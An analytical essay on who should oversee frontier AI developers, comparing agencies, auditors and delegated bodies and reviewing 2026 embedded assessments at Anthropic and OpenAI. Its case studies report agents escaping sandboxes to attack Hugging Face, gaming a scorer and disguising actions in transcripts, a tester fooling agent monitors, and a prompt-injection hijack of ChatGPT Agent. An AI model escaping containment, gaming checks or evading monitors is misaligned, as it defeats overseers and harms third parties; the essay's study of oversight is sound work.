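# Who should oversee frontier AI: government agencies, third-party auditors and delegated private bodies compared

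## Overseers, access, and how to tell their effects apart

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of private companies, the developers, build nearly all of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Much of what determines whether such a system is safe happens inside the developer: the data and methods used to train it, the tests it failed, the work the company already gives it, and the controls around that work. Outsiders can check these things only if they have access to the models, machines, staff and records.

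Developers and governments are now deciding who gets access to frontier AI systems to assess them. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that will work with the company's internal systems. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to bring in qualified outside evaluators, and that an Illinois bill, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party for an annual audit.

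This leaves open whether it matters who does the overseeing. A civil servant, a nonprofit researcher and a licensed private inspector might find and report the same faults if they had the same access. In that case, the argument should be about access, and the choice of overseer is a detail. If they would find or report different faults, the overseer has to be chosen carefully.

### Three kinds of overseer

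An overseer is a body outside the developer's management that checks the developer's systems or conduct. A government agency is an overseer with public staff, whether or not the law lets it demand access. One example is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before developers release them. According to Brundage and colleagues, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

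A third-party auditor is a private or nonprofit body, such as METR, that assesses a developer and is independent of it. People in the field more often say "evaluator" or "assessor", and Brundage and colleagues reserve "audit" for a stricter assessment than anyone yet performs, but "auditor" can cover all of these bodies.

A delegated intermediary is a private body that a government authorises to certify, verify or inspect on its behalf. The best-known case is in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees approve parts of the 737 MAX airliner in the agency's name. Two of the aircraft later crashed. Brundage and colleagues conclude from this case that delegating audits creates dangerous conflicts of interest. Boeing is an extreme case, since the delegates worked for the company whose aircraft they were approving. A government can also delegate to a separate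 firm.

A delegate differs from an auditor in that its certificate has legal effect, whereas an auditor's opinion carries only as much weight as its readers' trust gives it. The same firm could do both jobs at different times.

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep skilled people and to keep pace with new models, and that leaving audits to private bodies stops one institution from holding all the power over AI. They also think a purely private system would be inadequate, because somebody has to set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors. These arguments are about structure and aren't backed by a measured comparison of public and private auditors. Several of the paper's many contributors work at organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research.

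### What access consists of

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) breaks model access into three components: the aspect of the model on offer (its code, its training data, its outputs), the style of access (sampling, inspecting, fine-tuning, modifying) and the group that receives it. This definition works well for a developer writing an access policy, but a comparison of overseers has to treat the receiving group as a separate variable. Otherwise, the effects of the type of overseer can't be distinguished from the effects of the access it has.

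The shallowest useful access lets an examiner send a model prompts, usually through a programming interface, and read the answers. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) lists what else a serious outside examiner needs. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts leave hidden. The "base model", a version without the safety training, shows what a user could do after getting round the safeguards. Earlier and smaller versions help an examiner predict what the next model will be able to do. Access to the model's internals lets an examiner inspect its weights (the numbers set by training) or the activity those weights produce during a task, though in 2023 the paper described evaluation methods of this sort as being in their infancy. Training data may help explain why a model fails where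 it does.

Even complete access to a model doesn't show an overseer how the company around it operates. Charnock and colleagues therefore add access to infrastructure, staff and documents. Infrastructure includes the systems that monitor AI agents, the sandboxes (sealed environments) meant to contain them, and the training environments. Access to staff can include interviews, questionnaires, meetings and internal messaging channels. Documents include incident reports, agent logs and board minutes. They think most assessments need all three, because each can be used to check the others. An overseer might read a written procedure for handling alarms, hear from an engineer that nobody has time to follow it, and then trigger an alarm to see what happens.

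Employee-level access is roughly the access that the developer's own risk or alignment staff have. Charnock and colleagues would make it the default, with the developer giving a reason whenever it refuses a request. In practice, the term is used loosely. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reproduces OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on the evaluation: model checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with the researchers responsible. But in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees.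 OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the pre-approved list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but judged that it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September.

"Deep" and "shallow" are simplifications, because an overseer could have the weights but no interviews, or the reverse. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, interviewed AI researchers and found that the access they needed varied greatly with the subject of the research. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports little consensus on protocols or scope for outside assessments and identifies the depth of access as a central difficulty.

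### Authority, independence and competence

Access is easy to confuse with three other things that an overseer may have or lack.

Authority is legal power to compel access, order changes or impose penalties. Regulators in older industries have a lot of it. Charnock and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant, that the federal supervisor of national banks keeps a permanent presence at the largest ones, and that an American slaughterhouse cannot kill animals for food unless a federal inspector is there. Embedded assessment in AI rests on contracts, so an auditor with a desk, a company laptop and access to every log may have no authority to do more than report what it finds. An agency can have strong legal powers but no staff who understand the logs.

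An overseer is independent if the company it assesses does not influence its selection, pay, scope or publication. Anderljung and colleagues describe independence as the developer at least partly giving up control over who does the checking, what they are paid, which questions and methods are allowed, who gets which access, and what happens to the results. Anthropic's own test is that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. This test covers financial ties but not selection, and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that experts worry about Anthropic and OpenAI both picking their own reviewers.

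Access is on Anderljung and colleagues' list, and it bears on independence because, they write, whoever grants access holds a de facto veto over the whole exercise. How much access an auditor has is therefore a separate question from who controls it. An auditor that sees everything this year may see nothing next year if it publishes something harsh, and knowing this, it may soften what it writes. Independence can also be partial. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under scoped rules of access, with a right to tell the public what those rules prevented it from seeing, so that readers can allow for the limits.

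Competence includes skill and the time and computing power to use it. It does not correspond neatly to the type of overseer. Brundage and colleagues think governments are at a disadvantage in keeping up with frontier models, but Anderljung and colleagues point out that a few government bodies may be the only ones that know how to counter biological weapons.

### What good oversight means

Oversight quality has three parts: how many real faults the overseer finds, how truthfully it reports them, and whether anyone fixes them. An overseer can do well on one part and badly on another.

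Volkswagen built cars that met emissions limits only while regulators were testing them. The regulators' legal authority did not help them find the fault as long as they ran the expected test. The auditors of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, failed to uncover and report fraud. Anderljung and colleagues attribute this to a combination of causes, including a lack of independence from Enron's management, formulaic auditing standards, and insufficient expertise and resources on the committee that oversaw the auditors.

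Reporting can fail even when the assessment succeeds. Charnock and colleagues discuss an "exit clause" that would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that an assessment had taken place. They recognize that it might persuade more companies to take part. But under such a clause, an overseer could find every fault and the public might not learn of any of them.

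Problems can be corrected only if someone has the power to act on them. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting serious findings to a named senior employee, then to the board or a similar body, and in exceptional cases to government. If no one can compel the developer to act, each of these steps depends on its willingness to make changes.

Access and competence probably matter most for finding faults, independence for reporting them, and authority for getting them fixed, though this is a guess to test against cases. It would explain why a single score for "good oversight" can mislead, since an overseer that finds more faults may still get fewer fixed.

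### A model and an invented example

Suppose for the moment that quality is a single number and only two things affect it:

Q = a + bA + cT

Q is oversight quality, measured for example by the number of faults reported. A is access, equal to 1 if deep and 0 if shallow. T is the type of overseer, equal to 1 for an agency and 0 for an auditor. Adding delegated intermediaries would require a second type variable but wouldn't change the reasoning. The constant a is the quality an auditor achieves with shallow access, and b is the gain from deep access. The identity effect, c, is the difference between the two types of overseer that remains when access is equal.

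Now an example with invented numbers. Somebody plants 20 faults in a system before each assessment, so that the right answer is known. Any overseer, public or private, finds 12 of them with deep access and 6 with shallow access, and reports all it finds. So a is 6, b is 6 and c is zero. Agencies have deep access in 8 of their 10 assessments, auditors in 2 of 10. The averages are

agencies: (8 × 12 + 2 × 6) / 10 = 10.8

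auditors: (2 × 12 + 8 × 6) / 10 = 7.2

Agencies report half as many faults again as auditors do. A newspaper could print both figures accurately and conclude that the state makes the better inspector, and it would be wrong about the reason. In general, the gap between the averages is

c + b × (agencies' share of deep access − auditors' share of deep access)

which here comes to 0 + 6 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 3.6, the entire difference.

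Now suppose the auditors worry about their next contract. With deep access, they still find 12 faults but report only 9. With shallow access, they find 6 and report the same proportion, or 4.5 on average.

| Faults reported, out of 20 (invented) | Agency | Auditor who reports everything | Auditor who reports three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep access | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Shallow access | 6 | 6 | 4.5 |
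| Average over ten assessments | 10.8 | 7.2 | 5.4 |

The bottom row mixes the effects of access and type. Everyone within each row above it has the same access, so the problem shows in the differences between 12 and 9 and between 6 and 4.5. The gap in the averages has grown from 3.6 to 5.4. Unequal access still accounts for 3.6 of it, and silence accounts for the other 1.8.

The value of c is now 3 with deep access and 1.5 with shallow access, so the simple formula needs another term for the combination of overseer and access. With shallow access, a timid auditor may look almost as good as a bold one, because neither sees much that it could keep quiet about. A comparison made at that stage could badly understate how much the choice of overseer will matter once access deepens.

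Real audits are also harder to interpret than this example. A reader who counts nine faults in a published report cannot tell whether the auditor missed three others or found and withheld them. Missed faults call for better training, whereas withheld faults call for someone else to pay the auditor. Finding out which happened requires access to the auditor's notes or a second team to repeat the audit. Outside an experiment, nobody would know that there were 20 faults in total, so a short list could mean either that the system is safe or that the search was poor.

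### When the type of overseer decides the access

Agencies' more frequent access, which the example treats as accidental, is usually systematic. A statute can give an agency access that an auditor has to negotiate for. Even in AI, where most access is voluntary, government involvement and deeper access have tended to go together. Brundage and colleagues found that as of December 2025 most evaluators could only query models from outside, while the few experiments with deeper access included collaborations with government institutes.

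If an overseer gets access because it is an agency, then the 3.6 extra faults are a real advantage of agencies, even when c is zero. In this example, a minister who must choose between an agency with a legal right of entry and an auditor without one should choose the agency, even though the difference comes only from access. But a legislature drafting a new law can grant the right of entry to whomever it likes, and if it gives auditors the same right, the advantage disappears.

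Comparing overseers with equal access measures c alone, while comparing them overall also includes the effect of the access each type gets. The two comparisons can favor different overseers. For example, auditors might be better at finding problems when both see the same things, but agencies might still find more because they see more. Much of the disagreement about who should inspect AI companies seems to me to come from people making different comparisons.

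Even when agencies and auditors have equal access, c combines the effect of being public or private with the effects of differences in authority, competence and who pays them. For example, if auditors withhold a quarter of their findings because the company pays them, having someone else pay them might solve the problem even though they would still be private.

### Comparisons that can separate the two

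If agencies always had deep access and auditors never did, the data could not separate the effect of access from the effect of the overseer's identity. In the invented example, agencies would average 12 and auditors 6. Those averages fit an access effect (b) of 6 with no identity effect, but they also fit an identity effect of 6 with no access effect. Separating the two requires some agencies without deep access or some auditors with it.

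One way to separate the effect of access from that of overseer type is to compare the same overseer's results under different access. The type stays fixed, so a difference in results points to access. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI on different terms, which allows such a comparison, though the two companies also differ in other ways. Following one auditor at one company before and after its access deepens would remove the differences between companies, but systems change and developers fix problems in the meantime, which could also affect the results.

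The other way is to give different overseers the same access, ideally to the same system in the same weeks. Differences in what they find and report then point to c. To explain c, one would then vary the pay or the powers while keeping the overseer and the access the same.

Both comparisons are misleading if the developer chooses who examines what, and when. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers who can choose whether to be assessed may be more willing to commission assessments when they expect favourable findings. Even an honest auditor will report few faults if it is invited only at such times. A developer might also give the deepest access to the overseer it expects to be most lenient, which would make deep access seem less effective than it is. Using a lottery or a fixed rota takes these choices away from the developer. The arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in late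 2026 lack this safeguard, since each company picked its own assessors.

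## Same evaluator, different access: METR at Anthropic and OpenAI

During 2026, METR, which studies the risk that people lose control of AI systems, examined both Anthropic and OpenAI from the inside, with very different amounts of access. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for this work, though developers have given it access and tokens (the units of text used to meter model use). Payment, which might make an auditor more lenient, therefore varies little between these engagements. METR has other funding, and its *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

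### Three weeks with Anthropic's monitors

AI developers rely heavily on their own models as agents to write code and run experiments. Monitors, often AI models themselves, read what the agents do and flag anything suspicious. In March 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring and security around Anthropic's agents to find out what a misbehaving agent could get away with. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. METR (2026) describes the access Anthropic gave as substantial and says staff answered Rein's questions throughout.

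Rein found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. Some agent activity escaped monitoring, and he could reliably fool the monitors. He suspected the system contained at least 5 to 20 basic flaws of this kind. Anthropic closed one gap within 24 hours and later patched some of the others. Rein expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a highly misaligned model within days or weeks, but not every attack. METR concluded that none of the flaws severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on sabotage risk.

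Rein also tested whether the agents of the time could have exploited what he found. He gave models 32 ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls, half good and half bad, and asked which were which. The best model was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A human specialist was right about 90% of the time on a sample of 12. Rein wrote that much of his confidence in the monitoring rested on the agents not knowing how it worked.

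By his account, many of the flaws were easy to guess, but many others were far from obvious without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An examiner who could only send prompts to the model would have missed the less obvious flaws and could not have confirmed the rest.

Rein wrote a 26-page report. Anthropic received all of it, and some of his METR colleagues received a redacted version. In March, the public learned only that he had found weaknesses and that Anthropic had patched some. METR published the details in May. Its account doesn't mention payment for the exercise. Charnock and colleagues note that it describes no formal procedure for cases where Anthropic declined to fix something, and no test of what happens after a monitor raises an alarm.

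### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI called METR in after an accident in July 2026, when agents it was testing on a set of hacking exercises got out of their isolated environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform other developers use to share models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out what three outsiders could establish about the accident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI from the evening of 29 July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all.

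They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board the agents had made themselves. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the exercises' automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions in the record, always on a small scale.

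OpenAI decided which dates were in scope. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation and its planned remedies. On 28 July, the day before the visit began, METR had published a proposal for investigations of this kind. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to establish how the agents had behaved and then look for the root cause: whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's countermeasures would work. The visit examined only the behaviour. METR had acknowledged that a full investigation might take weeks or months and that a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner.

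The team had considerable access within its scope. It received about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the message board, and it spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But it could not question the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, and it had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure.

Its access also grew between visits. For the first two, the team worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, which may overrepresent the agents most involved. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI used a simple search for agents that had touched the message board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. Wijk and colleagues believe the broader data greatly strengthened their report. On the third visit, they also learned that a recurring term in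 the messages, which they had taken for a phase of a project, was the name of an agent. The overseer, company and incident were the same before and after, so this is fairly good evidence that access improves findings, but the third visit also gave the team two more days and more conversations, which could explain part of the improvement.

The team also had far more material than its three people could read, a problem that more access could not have solved. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team handed most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model made by OpenAI, the company it was evaluating. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. The analysis agents made errors that the team did not notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of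 deliberate deception but could not rule it out.

METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. When it did, the two sides looked for wording that would show readers something was missing. The public report states at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions. The team's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 such quotations in the public one. OpenAI also commented on tone and emphasis, and the team made some changes in response.

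Wijk and colleagues admit they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They write that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. This is unusually direct evidence of what can influence an evaluator's reporting. METR had refused payment but still wanted to be asked back, and outsiders cannot tell how much the wording changed as a result.

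### Employee-level access at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators on an ongoing basis, with desks, laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. The negotiations that followed were as much about publication as about access. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they were worried about their trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more flexible.

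On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the missing text. OpenAI's redaction rights in August were much wider and covered nearly anything non-public.

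The ban on sharing information about architecture could matter. One of Reuters' sources said that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk. For instance, if a new design made a model's reasoning harder for monitors to read, METR's team might notice the change but not be allowed to learn what caused it.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. Those in the third also get employee-like access, with similar publication rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk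 report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face.

Under this scheme, an evaluator with little access also has little freedom to publish. This makes the value of access hard to measure, because if first-tier evaluators publish fewer faults, they may have seen less, or Anthropic may have withheld approval. The restriction is also hard to justify by secrecy alone, since an evaluator who has seen little has few secrets to reveal. A better argument is that a company wants to try out an evaluator it doesn't know before giving up control.

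Since the announcement, METR has published two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. But it began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025, a year before the six people got their laptops, so the two reviews can't be credited to the new access. As of 5 November, METR had listed no publication presented as the embedded team's own assessment.

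An earlier review is more informative about independence. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. One of its objections was that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the deepest access any of its evaluators has, so METR was able to criticise the company harshly in public and keep working with it, at least this once. But METR was criticising the reasoning in a document that Anthropic had offered for review. Its independence would be tested more if it exposed something the company had hoped to keep quiet.

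### One training run at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's commitment on 12 September by pledging to give outside evaluators employee-level access too. On 29 September, OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the accord's main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026).

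METR soon had access to OpenAI again. On 22 October, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks stress-testing the company's system for detecting misaligned behaviour by internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can sample copies of the model saved during that run and read records of the model's attempts at tasks, including what the monitors flagged. Within these limits, it sets its own priorities. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that METR had proposed a broad, less restricted survey of misalignment. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI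 has agreed in principle to another, broader assessment of its monitors, but the two organisations have not yet settled its scope.

Narrow access can still be deep. In August, METR's team could not query the model that had caused most of the trouble. In the new assessment, it will be able to run its own experiments on successive versions of a model and look for when bad behaviour began. That comes closer to root-cause analysis than anything OpenAI permitted after the breach. But OpenAI selected the run, so METR can't follow up a suspicion by examining another one.

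The other three assessors have different jobs and terms. Apollo's team will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. If an engineer tells Apollo that nobody follows a safety procedure, the public might therefore learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm an unspecified claim.

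Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI plan about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If so, few readers would call Goodfire an independent auditor, even if it does good research for OpenAI.

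OpenAI says these agreements fulfill its commitments under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. In the accounts above, the accord asks for outside auditing but doesn't specify employee-level access, so a set of limited pilots could satisfy it. The pilots don't satisfy Altman's pledge, because they bar access to internal messages and rely on approved lists of staff. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator.

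OpenAI replies that it wrote the rules with the assessors' input, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and calls this a first phase. OpenAI's point about the lack of standards is fair, but Anthropic had announced much broader terms a month earlier, which weakens the case that OpenAI could not have offered more. Nathan Calvin, one of the critics Mowshowitz quotes, calls METR's scope extremely narrow but considers the collaborations a reasonable first step.

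### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October, between the pledge and the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces posts in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR. He said that nobody gave him details or put anything in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the true reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

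OpenAI says all three broke clear rules on sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the recommendations in a letter the three had published. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* adds that, according to OpenAI, the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and nobody lost a job for raising safety concerns. These statements don't identify the information, so an outsider can't tell which account is right.

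Access to staff is useful to an assessor only if staff are willing to talk, and on either account the dismissals could discourage them. If the researchers are right, an employee can lose a job for helping an auditor. If OpenAI is right, the person it assigned to work with METR broke the rules on what he could share, and more junior colleagues may decide it is safest to share very little. The three say their dismissal has frightened former colleagues, though nobody has measured the effect. METR proposed on 14 October that developers should permit private interviews with staff, which would help, and would help more if the company could not later find out who had said what.

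Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to cut its ties with METR. It didn't, as the November agreement shows.

### Scope, duration, disclosure and escalation

Many of the differences between these engagements are design choices, which Charnock and colleagues examine. They propose that assessors cover at least three subjects: how companies monitor their internal agents, the security controls and permissions that limit what those agents can do, and whether the models are aligned (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend). METR has tested monitors at both companies, and its November agreement with OpenAI covers alignment in one training run. When they wrote in September, Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment that had tested security controls directly, even though a failure of those controls had let OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face.

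Charnock and colleagues compare assessments of fixed, flexible and continuous duration. A fixed period is easier to plan, but the assessor has to guess how long the work will take before knowing the systems, and OpenAI's two-day investigation tripled in length. A flexible assessment ends when the assessor has enough evidence, but people can disagree about how much is enough. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence because developers change their models and safeguards so often that findings soon go out of date. An assessor who stays can also check whether a fix works.

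The drawback of staying is that evaluators who share an office with the staff they assess may come to see things as those staff do, a risk that also arises with resident bank examiners. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators who aren't embedded should periodically review the findings. Those reviewers would need to see the evidence, but after the March exercise, only some of METR's staff received even a redacted report.

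The options for disclosure are to say nothing, to state only that an assessment took place, or to publish a summary or a detailed report. The paper recommends detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would have a narrow right to redact, and the assessor would state whether the redactions affect the conclusions. The developer would then publish its own response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepts and reasons for rejecting the others. Charnock and colleagues concede that a long report takes more work to clear and may expose weaknesses to attackers. But they note that the parties may agree to leave a near miss out of a summary because it did no harm, even though it revealed an important weakness.

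Escalation is the least developed part of the actual engagements. Anthropic fixed one of Rein's discoveries within a day without any formal procedure, but that was a software bug. A finding that called for delaying a model would meet more resistance. For that reason, Charnock and colleagues want findings to go beyond a senior employee, who may lack the authority to act or have reasons to play a problem down. They would add reporting to government later, because developers may stop volunteering for assessments if the findings could be reported to a regulator. The Illinois requirement for an annual audit would remove developers' choice about whether to be audited.

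### Separating access from everything else

| METR's engagement (2026) | People and time | What they could examine | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | One person, three weeks | Part of the agent monitoring and security systems, with staff to answer questions | Several new weaknesses, some since patched |
| OpenAI, July and August | Three people, including one from Redwood, six days | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and nine researchers | An account of the agents' behaviour, without root causes |
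| OpenAI, reported 22 October | Two people, including one from Redwood, three weeks | The internal misalignment monitoring system | A number of new weaknesses |
| Anthropic, announced 15 October | Six people, ongoing | Roughly what internal risk assessors see, except customer data, privileged material and architecture | None by 5 November |
| OpenAI, agreed 16 November | A short pilot | Model versions and records from one large training run | None yet |

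We can learn little about access from the number of faults METR found in each engagement, because the tasks were so different. Rein attacked a working system in March to find its weaknesses, while the team's task in August was to reconstruct something that had already happened. The agents had also changed. Rein judged in early March that Anthropic's agents knew too little about their surroundings to exploit the holes he found, but by July OpenAI's agents were developing methods for falsifying their own transcripts. The same monitoring system would therefore have been less safe in July than in March, regardless of who assessed it.

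The two three-week tests of monitors are the closest match. METR had similar tasks at both companies and found new weaknesses at each. This suggests that the thinner results on causes in August were due more to the scope and length of that visit than to anything peculiar to OpenAI. But the October team had an extra person and seven more months of experience. Nobody tried to find the same weaknesses from outside, so we don't know how many of them could be found only with inside access.

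METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) offers a better comparison, because METR put Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI through the same process in the same weeks. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered a long questionnaire about its monitoring and use of AI. Only Anthropic gave deeper access, by also having Rein work on site. METR's appendix on Anthropic includes the specific, tested weaknesses he found, which questionnaires would probably not have revealed.

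The companies' monitoring may also have differed, so the extra findings at Anthropic can't all be attributed to access. The report also gives companies an incentive to restrict access. A reader who counted faults would conclude that Anthropic had the worst monitoring of the four, when it may only have been examined the most thoroughly. As long as access is voluntary, a developer that grants more of it can look worse than a competitor that grants less. Giving every developer's assessors the same access would remove that disadvantage.

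These cases can't show whether the evaluator's identity matters, because METR was the evaluator in all of them. A government team with the same laptops might have found the same weaknesses and reported them more bluntly, or it might have waited three months for the laptops. METR's record does suggest that reporting depends on more than access and pay. Its staff had no fee at stake at OpenAI in August, but they still considered how their words would affect whether they were invited back.

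Both developers also chose METR knowing that it criticises their arguments in public, but negotiates redactions and takes care to stay on good terms. A company that feared METR's findings could have picked a gentler evaluator, or none. Google and Meta took part in the joint exercise in the spring, but METR's list of publications up to early November includes no embedded assessment of either company.

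## Government testers in Britain, the United States and the European Union

METR worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI because both companies invited it. The two best-known government testers, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also have no legal right of access and test models by agreement with developers. The European Union has given its AI Office, part of the European Commission, the power to examine a model without the developer's consent, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Comparing these bodies helps to separate the effect of using public staff from the effect of having legal power.

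### Testing by agreement

AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the US Department of Commerce. Neither has statutory power to demand a model from a developer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary.

AISI is much larger than CAISI. In 2025, it reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. Both budget figures are old, but the gap is so wide that it probably has not closed.

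Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, count 30 models that AISI assessed between 2023 and 2025. They sort access to a model into three levels: black-box (queries only), grey-box (a limited view of the internals) and white-box (everything from the weights to the development documents). AISI's published hacking tests don't fit neatly into any of these levels. AISI mostly runs the model and watches what it does, which is close to black-box access. But unlike ordinary customers, it often gets the model before release and without the filters that block hacking requests.

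CAISI's best-documented discovery concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI gave CAISI early access in 2025, which helped the team understand the system, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws but at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a hijacking attack, which plants instructions that the agent reads and obeys, and about half of its attempts succeeded. A real attacker could have controlled the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. Since the team attacked a product already on sale, its skill probably mattered at least as much as its early access.

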